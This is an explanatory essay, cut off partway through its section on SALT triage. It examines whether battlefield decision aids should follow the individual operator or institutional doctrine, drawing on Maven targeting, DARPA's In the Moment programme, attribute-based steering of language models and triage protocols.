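# Aligning battlefield decision aids to the operator or to doctrine

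## What battlefield decision aids do and what they can be aligned to

A battlefield decision aid is software that ranks, recommends or explains options for a person, who then makes the decision or delegates it to the software. Armed forces use or test such aids to sort casualties, choose what to strike and plan operations. The operator is the person who uses the aid, such as a medic, a targeting officer or a patrol leader. The operator's institution has its own guidance, including triage protocols, commanders' statements of purpose and rules on the use of force. In a broad sense, doctrine covers all of this guidance, although armed forces usually keep the word for published principles and treat rules on force as orders.

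The operator's judgement and doctrine usually lead to the same choice. When they differ, the aid's designers have to decide which one its recommendations follow.

### Triage, targeting and planning

Triage means sorting casualties when there is not enough treatment or transport for everyone. *Technical Support by Smart Glasses During a Mass Casualty Incident* explains that rescue services in many countries use a fixed procedure to assign each person to a colour-coded category. APPRAISE-HRI, a phone app from the US Army's medical researchers, helps with one part of triage, assessing the risk of uncontrolled bleeding. It takes heart rate and blood pressure from a monitor over Bluetooth and places the casualty in one of three risk groups within ten minutes. The developers trained it on data from about 2,000 trauma patients, and a blind validation study used data from 6,000 more at nine sites,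 according to the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *FDA Clears First AI Software for Hemorrhage Triage of Combat Casualties*. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the app in April 2024 to inform the medic, not to diagnose or direct treatment, according to Innolitics' database of device clearances.

APPRAISE-HRI estimates one casualty's condition and leaves the medic to rank casualties. In *Integrating Wearable Sensor Data With an AI-Based, Protocol-Flexible Triage Platform*, Alnuaimi (2025) proposes a platform that would also assign a triage category, using live data from sensors that soldiers wear and whichever protocol the user had selected.

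The data company Palantir builds the main American targeting system, the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box, and human analysts check the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff.

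Maven's heaviest use so far came in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 in 38 days. Commanders could ask for lists by type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). A version of xAI's Grok was also involved, according to sworn Pentagon testimony reported in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved Maven to other models. A senior official quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all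 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) said the change happened "months ago".

Planning aids help with larger, slower decisions. Maven can draft possible courses of action from libraries of intelligence reports, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense for *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. COA-GPT, an experimental platform that the US Army tried out at Fort Irwin in July 2026, generates courses of action and lets a staff compare them. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), COA-GPT's programme manager, Amar Marathe, says that communicating intent clearly to machines is a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory partly addresses this by letting leaders draw on a shared map. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how similar aids could speed up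 ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle in which air staffs plan each day's sorties.

### The alignment target and the difficult decision

An alignment target is the person, rule or statement of purpose that an aid's recommendations should match. In some software, the target is an input. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source framework in which each decision-making algorithm implements one function. The function takes a scenario, a list of possible choices and, optionally, an alignment target, and it returns a choice, so changing the target means changing one argument.

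In one of their triage scenarios, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief has the worse injuries. With no target, the language model chose to treat the thief first because of the severity of the injuries. The researchers then set the target to high "moral desert", a tendency to give weight to what people deserve, and the same model chose the other casualty, citing that person's "moral merit". A target can also combine several such tendencies. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) gives the example of high fairness with low risk aversion, which a user could set at the time of use.

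Ravichandran and colleagues treat the choices of the baseline model, the version without a target, as a reflection of its implicit biases and preferences. If designers don't choose a target, the model's decisions are therefore still guided by tendencies left over from training, which nobody in the chain of command chose.

For many decisions, an aid gives the same advice whether it is aligned to the operator or to doctrine. If a casualty is bleeding heavily from a leg wound and the medic has a tourniquet, any competent medic will stop the bleeding, and any sensible protocol requires it. The choice of target matters when competent people would choose differently, including when an experienced operator disagrees with the experts who wrote the protocol.

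DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a programme called In the Moment (ITM) around such cases and announced it in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). DARPA calls a decision difficult when trusted decision-makers disagree about it, it has no right answer, and uncertainty, lack of time and conflicting values make it hard to settle. Engineers can score a self-driving car against traffic signs and the rules of the road, but they have no agreed answers for scoring an algorithm on difficult decisions. DARPA took its solution from medical imaging, where radiologists often dispute the exact edge of an organ. Researchers compare the algorithm's boundary with the spread of boundaries that experts drew, and they rate the algorithm as comparable to a human if its line falls within that spread. ITM set out to do the same with decisions by collecting trusted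 people's responses to hard scenarios and seeing where the algorithm's responses fall among them.

The idea has two limits. First, a decision with no right answer can still have wrong ones. Radiologists may disagree about the exact edge of a liver but agree that an outline in the wrong part of the body is wrong. Second, disagreement about values differs from a mistake of fact. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of Epic Fury, to an out-of-date map, and no choice of alignment target would have corrected that map.

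DARPA's case for adjustable aids also leaves open whether to align them to the operator or to doctrine. Matt Turek, then ITM's manager, argued against building one fixed set of risk values into military software because combat changes quickly and the commander's intent differs between scenarios. His argument supports making the alignment target easy to change, but it doesn't obviously support aligning aids to the individual operator, since the commander's intent comes from the institution.

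### Advice and delegation

An advisory aid leaves the decision with the operator. The Pentagon classes its Agent Network as advisory. The network's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

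Under delegation, the operator hands the decision itself to the software, and this is the arrangement ITM studies. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines the trust that the programme studies as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. DARPA planned to measure this trust by showing triage professionals the responses of a human colleague, a baseline algorithm and an algorithm aligned to human attributes, without revealing which was which, and asking whom they would delegate to.

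The choice of alignment target matters more when the operator delegates decisions to the aid than when the aid only advises. An operator who receives advice still judges the case and can overrule the aid, so an aid aligned to doctrine can serve as a check on the operator. Once the operator has delegated, the alignment target determines the decision, and a mismatch that would have briefly irritated an operator receiving advice can put the wrong casualty on the helicopter. An aid that closely matches the operator may add little as an adviser, because it repeats what the operator already thought, but as a delegate it does exactly what the operator asked for.

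The line between the two is less firm in practice than on paper, because an operator who has no time to disagree has in effect delegated the decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers worked in parallel, so this was not the time that any one reviewer had, but Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment calls the windows for review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry add that a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates invites too much deference. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts the gain in speed but argues that analysts must still know when to question the machine's recommendations.

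Software that only advises also filters options before the operator sees them. If it presents three, it has discarded others by some standard, and that standard becomes hard to inspect when many agents are involved. A Pentagon intelligence security official says in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that keeping track of every agent's performance is a major challenge. Because advisory software filters options, its alignment target matters too, though less visibly.

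### Procedure, purpose and permission

"Align the aid to doctrine" is an incomplete instruction, because the main pieces of doctrine differ in kind.

A protocol is a procedure whose fixed steps lead from what a medic observes to a category or an action, so two medics who observe the same signs should reach the same result. In 2021, the US Army added SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport), a protocol for mass-casualty events, to its medical doctrine.

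Commander's intent is a few sentences in which the commander states the operation's purpose and what the situation should look like at the end. Subordinates use it when the plan fails and they cannot ask for new orders. It leaves the method open, so two able officers can follow the same intent in different ways.

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that state when, where, against whom and how military units may use force. A rule may allow a patrol to fire on a certain kind of vehicle without recommending it. Commanders often make the rules stricter than the law requires, for political or operational reasons.

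A decision aid would have to use protocols, commander's intent and rules of engagement differently. It can compute an answer from a protocol. Commander's intent gives it only a standard for comparing options, and someone has to interpret that intent first. Rules of engagement exclude some options but don't determine the choice among the rest.

Rules of engagement (ROE), commander's intent and protocols also differ in how strictly they bind. The law of war stands above all three. It consists of treaties and customary rules that bind states, commanders and individual soldiers. No order can authorise what it forbids, and a soldier must refuse an order that is clearly unlawful. ROE are orders, and a soldier who breaks them can face a court martial. Commander's intent normally reaches subordinates as part of an order, so they must pursue its purpose but can choose the means within the ROE. Protocols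 and other published guidance usually bind least. American commanders, for instance, should follow joint doctrine unless they judge the circumstances exceptional, and a medic may depart from a triage protocol for a good clinical reason. But if a commander orders strict adherence to a protocol, it gains the force of an order.

### One evacuation seat, two casualties

An invented case, with invented numbers, illustrates the differences. A medic has two casualties and one seat left on the evacuation helicopter. Casualty A is a soldier from the medic's own unit, and Casualty B is a wounded enemy prisoner.

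| Casualty | Chance of survival without the seat | Chance of survival with the seat | Gain from the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, soldier of the medic's own unit | 40% | 60% | 20 percentage points |
| B, wounded prisoner | 35% | 75% | 40 percentage points |

The expected number of survivors is 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95 if A gets the seat and 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15 if B gets it. Over a hundred such cases, sending B would save about twenty more lives.

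This medic might well choose A, out of loyalty or a belief that soldiers fight better when they know their own side will get them out. Another medic with the same training would look at the gain and send B. An aid aligned to the operator would therefore give the two medics different advice.

Many triage protocols sort casualties into broad categories. Both of these casualties could fall into the most urgent category, and a protocol that only assigns categories would leave them tied. A protocol that also ranked casualties within the category by expected benefit would favour B.

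*The commander.* The answer depends on the commander's purpose. If the unit has to hold a crossing for two more days, its morale may favor A. If the operation is meant to find out where the enemy keeps its reserves, a prisoner who might know is worth keeping alive, which favors B.

*The law.* The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, and it prohibits adverse distinctions in care on grounds such as nationality. The article covers treatment and care and does not mention seats on a helicopter, but giving A the seat because of A's uniform would be very hard to reconcile with it. On the numbers in the table, the medical reasons favour B. Even so, the same rule counts against sending B for the sake of an interrogation. ROE rank high among orders, but they have no bearing on the seat because they govern the use of force.

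The law still leaves the medic some judgement. Suppose the medic has watched A get worse over the last ten minutes and no longer believes the 40% estimate. If A's real chance without the seat is 15%, and the other figures hold, the seat raises A's chance by 45 points and B's by 40. The medic then has a medical reason to send A, but an aid that relied on the earlier estimate would still recommend B.

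## Aligning the aid to the individual operator

An aid aligned to the operator would back whichever of the two medics in the evacuation case was using it. ITM's researchers see this as the purpose of the design, but anyone who thinks that one of the medics must be wrong will see it as a defect.

### Why follow the operator at all

DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the solicitation that invited research teams to bid for the programme, argues that an error rate means little because there are no right answers, so the people who would rely on the software need some other reason to trust it.

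ITM looks for a reason to align an aid to its operator in the way experts disagree. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) traces disagreement among trusted medics to stable traits, which, unlike random differences, give an aid something to align to. One medic tends to treat several moderately wounded soldiers before one who is close to death, because that saves more people, while another tends to treat the worst casualty first. Both choices are defensible, and each medic will probably favor the same choice next time, although how long such traits last is less certain.

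ITM's idea of trust as willingness to delegate is based on a model from organisational psychology, in which trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to what they do, whether or not one can monitor or control them. People accept that vulnerability when the risk looks small, and the solicitation uses similarity between two decision-makers as a proxy for the risk that the delegating person perceives. It contrasts this with a self-driving car, where the driver can't find out how the car weighs one risk against another and so begins with confidence in the manufacturer and learns the rest from experience. Insurance covers some of the mismatch between what the driver wanted and what the car did, but combat triage has no equivalent.

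The argument works well for one of DARPA's examples, a senior surgeon who commands a combat support hospital. The surgeon has the training and authority to make triage decisions, and would probably answer for every one made in the hospital, including the software's. It is reasonable for the surgeon to hand decisions only to software that decides as they would.

DARPA's other example is a small unit whose members have little medical training. There the software would imitate a chosen group of triage experts, who would become the standard for the whole force. Such a standard is close to doctrine, except that it consists of examples instead of rules. The software isn't aligned to the operator, because the operator is a novice whose judgement isn't worth copying.

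The case for matching the individual therefore depends on the institution already trusting that individual's judgement. The programme's own definitions support this. According to DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a key attribute shapes an expert's difficult decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". So the aid must first be medically competent, and alignment settles only the choices that medical knowledge leaves open. Even for the surgeon, the argument shows at most that he or she would delegate decisions to a matching aid, not that the aid would decide well.

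### The programme's phases and teams

DARPA planned two phases and made the second one harder in both setting and target.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 months | 18 months |
| Setting | Triage in small, isolated units | Mass-casualty triage |
| Alignment target | The largest cluster within a group of trusted people | One trusted person |
| Goal: how often triage professionals prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline | 60% | 85% |
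| Goal: correlation between alignment score and reported trust | 0.3 | 0.5 |

One passage of the solicitation gives the second delegation goal as 80%, but Kitware, one of the companies that build the algorithms, also uses 85% in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. Kitware dates the start of Phase 2 to April 2025. By then the programme had taken on a second field, cyber defence, and the problem of conflicting attributes.

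In Phase 1, an algorithm succeeded if it decided like a typical member of a trusted group. DARPA expected the group to have perhaps three to five people and did not require them to agree. Only Phase 2 requires alignment to one person. DARPA expected this to be harder because one person's choices vary less than a group's, so the algorithm has a narrower range of choices to match. It allowed the teams to start from the group's profile and adjust it to the individual.

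DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists the teams. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology develop ways to measure people's attributes. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build algorithms that express those attributes, and CACI runs the evaluation. DARPA barred the evaluator from also holding a contract to measure attributes or build algorithms. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy, law and ethics.

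The 2022 solicitation excluded any approach that needed a human to make the difficult decisions during the evaluation or in operational use. By June 2023, Turek expected the work to also support semi-automated systems, in which a person can override the algorithm.

### Which attributes to measure

Aligning an aid to a person first requires deciding which of the person's features matter. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* uses six attributes drawn from psychology and from interviews with triage experts. Later ITM experiments use another four, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues define in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

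| Attribute | Set | A person who scores high on it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | First six | sticks to the rules, even when this seems to waste time or effort |
| Fairness | First six | treats people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions |
| Risk aversion | First six | prefers predictable outcomes, even at some cost in expected benefit |
| Continuing care | First six | keeps treating the current patient instead of switching to a new one |
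| Moral desert | First six | favours patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others |
| Utilitarianism | First six | tries to save the most people, even by withholding care that is unlikely to help |
| Merit focus | Later four | ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Later four | favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
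| Personal safety | Later four | puts their own safety first when danger threatens |
| Search or stay | Later four | looks for more casualties instead of treating the ones already found |

The two sets overlap. Merit focus is close to moral desert, affiliation focus is roughly one form of low fairness, and search or stay is the reverse of continuing care. Personal safety has no clear counterpart in the older set. Several of these tendencies are uncomfortable to build into a medical aid, and the law of war may forbid acting on some of them, especially affiliation focus.

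The list of attributes has changed repeatedly. Cohn and colleagues began with willingness to deny care, concern for quality of life and concern for the mission. They then tried maximization, orthodoxy and sacred values, and later tested volume of life (how much a medic cares about the number of survivors) together with quality of life (how much the medic cares about survivors' later functioning). In September 2025, DARPA confirmed that no canonical set existed and that it was still looking for one that predicts trust. An aid that agrees with its operator on all four attributes may therefore still differ on a fifth that nobody measured.

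Protocol focus makes obedience to doctrine a personal trait. Turek likewise lists "rule following", along with risk tolerance, among the human characteristics that an algorithm could copy. If an operator scores low on protocol focus, an aid that matches this operator will make exceptions to the triage protocol whenever the operator would, and will succeed by ITM's measure. The protocol still influences the advice, but only as much as the operator's temperament allows. An institution that writes protocols partly to restrain people who don't like following them will object that such an aid loosens the restraint for those people.

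### Questions without right answers

ITM's researchers measure attributes with probes, which are questions that ask a person to make a decision about a scenario, usually by choosing from a short list. Forced choices work well because each option can represent a high or low level of one attribute. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 such scenarios for the 2024 dataset. Each scenario's writer labelled the options, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

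Cohn and colleagues combined probes with standard psychological questionnaires. In a typical probe, the participant sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Participants who care most about the number of survivors should favour the casualty who can be saved, and the others should favour the more critical one. In an early study, ten people, some medical and some not, gave 28 answers each, and these fell into recognisable clusters. The next main study had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, and used text and virtual reality.

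Realism was less useful than the team had hoped, because participants often couldn't tell how badly hurt the casualties were and so couldn't apply whatever strategy they had. The researchers then added a standard injury-severity estimate for each casualty, which made the trade-off visible without prescribing how to resolve it.

The number of questions is a harder problem. According to the team's preliminary analysis, an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. A handful would give too imprecise an estimate. If a medic favours the unit's own casualties in half of all comparable cases, six yes-or-no probes would estimate that tendency with a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and forty would reduce it to about 8.

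The team used far fewer probes than it wanted: about 12 per attribute in the study with 32 participants and six in the next. They treated the shortage as an experimental limitation and tried to make up for it statistically. DARPA had also pushed to keep the number low. Its solicitation capped the total at hundreds of questions across all the scenarios in a field, and the agency hoped that service members could one day answer the probes themselves as the last step before accepting an aid.

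### From answers to a profile

Cohn and colleagues summarise the answers by representing each attribute as a probability distribution, which shows how often the person's choices fall at each level. An average would not distinguish a medic who always takes the middle course from one who swings between extremes, since both can average 0.5.

To get a smooth curve from a few answers, they use a kernel density estimate. The method places a small bump over each observed value and averages the bumps:

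f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here n is the number of answers, xᵢ is the attribute value of the i-th answer, and K is the bump, often a bell curve, whose width has to be chosen. Wide bumps smooth over gaps between answers but also blur real differences between people.

The researchers produce the same kind of curve for the aid and compare the two with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a person's distribution P and an aid's distribution Q, the standard definition is:

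JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) × log₂[P(x) / M(x)]

The divergence is the average of how far each distribution lies from their midpoint M, which is the mean of the two distributions. For smooth curves, an integral replaces the sum. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment score on the 0-to-1 scale DARPA intended.

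An aid can score high even when its choices differ substantially from the operator's. Suppose a medic chooses the option that saves more people in 80% of cases. An aid that does so in 70% has a divergence of about 0.01 and a score of 0.99. An aid that does so in only 40% has a divergence of about 0.12 and still scores 0.88, although, unlike the medic, it usually chooses the other option.

The score also compares overall patterns, so it can miss disagreements over individual cases. The medic and the aid might both save the larger group 80% of the time but disagree about which cases are the exceptions. DARPA's solicitation addressed this by requiring an aligned algorithm to show the same attributes in the same contexts, which a developer would have to check case by case.

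Distributions did spread the scores out enough to tell good matches from poor ones. When Cohn's team used a single number as the target, even decisions they had designed as ideal matches scored only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1.

### Steering the aid towards the profile

ITM's developers have used three main methods to make software choose in line with a given profile. The most traditional is case-based reasoning. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) describes it step by step. The system builds a library of past decisions, where each entry holds the situation, the choice, an analysis of the choice's likely consequences and the attribute value it expressed. In a new situation, the system lists the possible decisions and finds the most similar stored cases for each. It then estimates each decision's attribute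 value by averaging the values of those cases, giving more weight to closer matches, and picks the decision whose estimate is closest to the target.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* uses prompting, which needs no library. It gives a language model a written description of the attribute and of how a person high or low in it behaves, and asks the model to choose. Because the answers vary between runs, the method adds a vote called weighted self-consistency. The model answers five times with the target description and five times with its opposite. Answers to the target prompt count for the chosen option, and answers to the opposite prompt count against it.

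The subtraction helps when a model tends to pick the same option whatever the prompt. Suppose the target is high fairness, and the model picks option A three times and B twice. With the low-fairness prompt, it picks A all five times. A plain majority of the target votes would select A. The weighted vote gives A 3 − 5 = −2 and B 2 − 0 = 2, so it selects B, the option that the high-fairness prompt made more likely.

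This was a clear advance in 2024. Llama 2 13B, a small open model of the time, matched low targets in 50.6% of cases with no alignment, 76.1% with prompting and 86.4% with the vote added. For high targets the figures were 49.4%, 79.6% and 83.0%. The two figures without alignment add up to 100% because an unaligned model makes the same choice whatever the target, so each choice matches one target and misses the other. The method didn't work for every model. With prompting and the vote, Falcon 7B's match with high targets fell from 60.6% to 46.5%, while its match with low targets rose only from 39.4% to 48.9%.

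In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) present few-shot comparative regression, a method in which the model scores the options instead of choosing one. For each attribute, the model receives a definition and five similar scenarios that already have scores. It then compares all the options, writes out its reasoning and gives each option a score between 0 and 1. The program treats these scores as coordinates and selects the option with the shortest straight-line distance to the target.

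In the evacuation case, suppose the model scores the two options on affiliation and merit. Giving the seat to Casualty A, the soldier from the medic's own unit, scores 0.9 on affiliation and 0.5 on merit. Giving it to Casualty B, the prisoner, scores 0.1 on affiliation and 0.4 on merit. The case and its scores are invented.

| Operator's target (affiliation, merit) | Distance to A | Distance to B | Recommendation |
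|---|---|---|---|
| Medic 1: (0.7, 0.3) | √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 | √(0.6² + 0.1²) = 0.61 | A |
| Medic 2: (0.1, 0.3) | √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.82 | √(0.0² + 0.1²) = 0.10 | B |

The options barely differ on merit, so affiliation determines the recommendation. With the merit target at 0.3, the recommendation switches at an affiliation target of about 0.52.

This calculation leaves out the chances of survival. B would gain more from the seat than A, but the aid would give Medic 1 the same advice however large the difference. The developers could add an attribute for expected survivors, and the result would then depend on how much Medic 1 cares about the number of survivors. If they leave it out, the aid will present a loyal medic as one who ignores medical considerations.

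This method has two advantages over prompting. A reviewer can see each score, the reasoning behind it, and which score determined the choice. The developers can also store the scores and apply a new operator's target without running the model again. The first answer is slower, though, because each attribute needs its own long prompt. Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a case, so that the system can handle several at once.

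### How well steering works

Later tests used different models, datasets and definitions of success. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) revised the 2024 triage scenarios and expanded the set to 200. Its method has the model list the relevant facts, weight them and drop the trivial ones before scoring each option. The percentages below give the share of choices that matched the target.

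| Source | Test | Model and method | Match with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues | The 62 triage scenarios | Four newer language models, prompting without votes | 65.7% to 75.3% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | The 62 triage scenarios | Kaleido-XXL, a model built to judge how values bear on a choice | 82.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 triage cases | GPT-4o with structured scoring | 79.25% |
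| Adams and colleagues | Moral questions from Reddit | Llama 3.3 70B with comparative regression | 58.9% |
| Adams and colleagues | Ratings of chatbot answers | Llama 3.3 70B with comparative regression | 68.4% |
| Mainali and colleagues | Health insurance choices | GPT-5, prompting with weighted votes | 89.5% |
| Mainali and colleagues | Health insurance choices | Case-based reasoning | 89.2% |

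Larger models did not reliably score higher. In the tests by Ravichandran's team, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 75.0% and one with 70 billion scored 74.1%. Both scored lower than Llama 2 13B had with the weighted vote a year earlier. The comparative method has low scores in the table, but it was tested on the hardest targets, with up to six attributes at once, and it beat prompting on the same material (54.8% and 57.2%). These two tests did not include triage.

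Some of the figures are based on very few scenarios. Only three of the 62 scenarios are about protocol focus, so Kaleido's perfect score on that attribute represents six correct choices, three for the high target and three for the low one.

The averages also combine high and low targets, and steering is less accurate for the low ones. GPT-4o with structured scoring matched 90.5% of high targets but only 68.0% of low ones, and with a simple prompt it matched only 22% of low targets. The high end of these attributes is often the conventionally good one, such as fairness, and general training seems to push models towards it. The match is therefore worst for operators whose values differ from the model's defaults, who are also the ones who most need a personal profile.

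Aligning an aid to a moderate person is also difficult, and most real operators are presumably nearer the middle than the extremes. Mainali and colleagues tested three invented people with low, medium and high tolerance for risk. The language models were nearly perfect on both extremes and scored 89.5% overall, which implies roughly 70% for the person in the middle. The researchers suspect this is partly because moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe in ordinary language without borrowing words from either extreme. Case-based reasoning, which can take any number as a target, did better on the person in the middle.

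The evidence closest to ITM's goal comes from McVay and colleagues. Their aligned AI matched its targets significantly better than an unaligned baseline on all four of the later attributes, on several pairs of attributes, and on four-attribute profiles taken from real participants. The result held for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. This shows that developers can move an aid towards a real person's profile, although beating the baseline is easier than reproducing that person's decisions.

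Civilian work suggests that capable models can also follow a priority stated in plain words. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) studied emergency triage, where a tool can rate patients as less or more urgent than they are. Much of a deployed tool's unsafe behaviour occurred because it had no instruction about which error to avoid first. When plain-language instructions stated how much worse one error was than the other, capable models moved towards the stated priority. Those priorities were clinical, so an institution could use the same technique as easily as an individual.

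### Can a few probes capture a person's judgement?

A sceptic can still object that the method may steer the aid accurately towards a profile that doesn't describe the operator.

In the evacuation case, a medic who favours the unit's own casualties in 60% of comparable cases has a true affiliation value of 0.6. This is above the switching point of 0.52, so the aid should recommend A. If six yes-or-no probes set the target, there is a 46% chance that the measured value falls below the switching point and the aid recommends B. With forty probes, the chance drops to about 13%. Smoothing the results with a kernel density estimate doesn't help much, because it adds no information about the medic.

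Cohn and colleagues calibrate their probes, which include both simple trade-off questions and realistic scenarios, by first giving them to a larger population. From the results, they estimate how likely people with a given attribute value are to choose each option in each probe. When a new operator answers the same probes, they use these estimates to infer which value best explains the operator's few answers.

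Suppose 80% of people who care strongly about the number of survivors choose a certain option, compared with 30% of people who don't. If an operator is equally likely to belong to either group, choosing that option raises the probability that they care strongly to about 73%. If they answer six equally informative probes and five answers point that way, the probability rises to about 97%, provided the answers are independent. Six good probes can therefore sort people into broad types, but they can't reliably separate a 0.5 from a 0.6, which is the precision needed for the medic near the switching point.

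When the team rescored its last study this way, the profiles became more accurate and predicted trust better, including for quality of life, where the fixed scores had given weak results. This was a reanalysis done after the first results were disappointing, so it needs confirmation on new participants. Calibration also assumes that the operator interprets the probes as the calibration population did. A medic who picks the "loyal" option for a clinical reason that the question's author overlooked will get the wrong profile, however large that population is.

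DARPA has not treated the matter as settled. In August 2025, more than three years after the programme's launch, its *SBIR* call for small-business research asked bidders to validate the hypothesis that attributes are identifiable, measurable and linked to what people decide. The most encouraging evidence comes from McVay and colleagues, who compared participants' probe answers with their behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise. The answers predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they tagged them. The results include no effect sizes, so they support a link between probe answers and behaviour but do not show that it is strong enough to guide the choice between A and B for a particular medic.

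## Aligning the aid to a triage protocol

The designers of an aid aligned to a triage protocol have to decide which protocol to use and what the aid should do when the protocol doesn't determine what to do. The aid doesn't need a profile of the medic, so it doesn't matter whether a particular medic's affiliation value is 0.5 or 0.6.

An institution can teach a protocol to thousands of people, check whether they followed it, and compare the categories they chose with what later happened to the casualties. That is much harder to do with one medic's judgement. According to *Toward a National Standard in Primary Mass Casualty Triage*, a triage method should be simple enough to use in chaos, quick, reproducible, and good at identifying the critically injured. It should also limit both overtriage (putting casualties in too urgent a category) and undertriage (putting them in one that isn't urgent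 enough).

Some steps of a triage protocol are easy to check. In *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, Kman, Way and colleagues put 282 emergency responders and medical trainees through a virtual incident with eleven casualties. SALT's two opening commands were given effectively by 264 of them, although only about a third had trained in SALT before.

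### SALT step by step

SALT began as a civilian project. American ambulance services used different triage systems across jurisdictions, and a committee of emergency physicians, surgeons and ambulance officials set out to find a national standard. The committee examined nine existing systems, decided that none had enough evidence, and combined their best parts into SALT, using expert opinion where data were missing (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, *Mass Casualty Triage*, 2008).

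The responder first sorts the whole group by voice, telling everyone who can walk to go to a chosen spot and everyone else to wave. The responder then assesses casualties individually, starting with those who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding. Those who wave or move with purpose come second, and the walkers come last. Most earlier systems automatically put walkers in the least urgent category, but the committee worried that some of them have serious injuries.

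Individual assessment starts with lifesaving interventions. The responder controls major bleeding, opens the airway, releases air trapped in the chest, gives antidotes by auto-injector, and considers two rescue breaths for a child. The responder attempts only interventions that are quick and that they have the training and equipment to perform.

The responder then works through a short chart, which the University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage Handout* reproduces. If the casualty is breathing, there are four checks:

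- Does the casualty obey commands or make purposeful movements?
- Is there a pulse at the wrist or another outlying point?
- Is the casualty free of respiratory distress?
- Is major bleeding under control?

One further question then settles the category.

| Category | Colour | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Red | Fails at least one check but is likely to survive given current resources |
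| Expectant | Grey | Fails at least one check and is unlikely to survive given current resources |
| Delayed | Yellow | Passes all four checks but has more than minor injuries |
| Minimal | Green | Passes all four checks and has only minor injuries |
| Dead | Black | Does not breathe even after lifesaving interventions |

SALT's last step is treatment or transport. *Field Triage*, a SALT guide from the medical supplier North American Rescue, puts immediate casualties first, then delayed, then minimal, with expectant casualties treated when resources permit. *Simulations for Augmented Reality Evaluation for Mass Casualty Incident Triage* (2026) ranks expectant casualties third, ahead of minimal ones, so a programmer coding SALT has to choose an order.

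### The two questions that need judgement

Most of the chart concerns things a responder can see or feel. Recognising respiratory distress takes some skill, but two competent people looking at the same casualty should usually agree. The exceptions are the final questions on the two branches, one about whether the casualty is likely to survive given current resources and the other about whether the injuries are only minor.

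SALT's designers deliberately left the survival question open. With thirty casualties, the same wound can be tagged red (immediate) if there are sixteen ambulances and grey (expectant) if there are four. Lerner and colleagues write that the definition of expectant should also vary with the responder's training and comfort with the category. A responder who finds the decision too hard can tag the casualty immediate and leave the decision to someone more senior.

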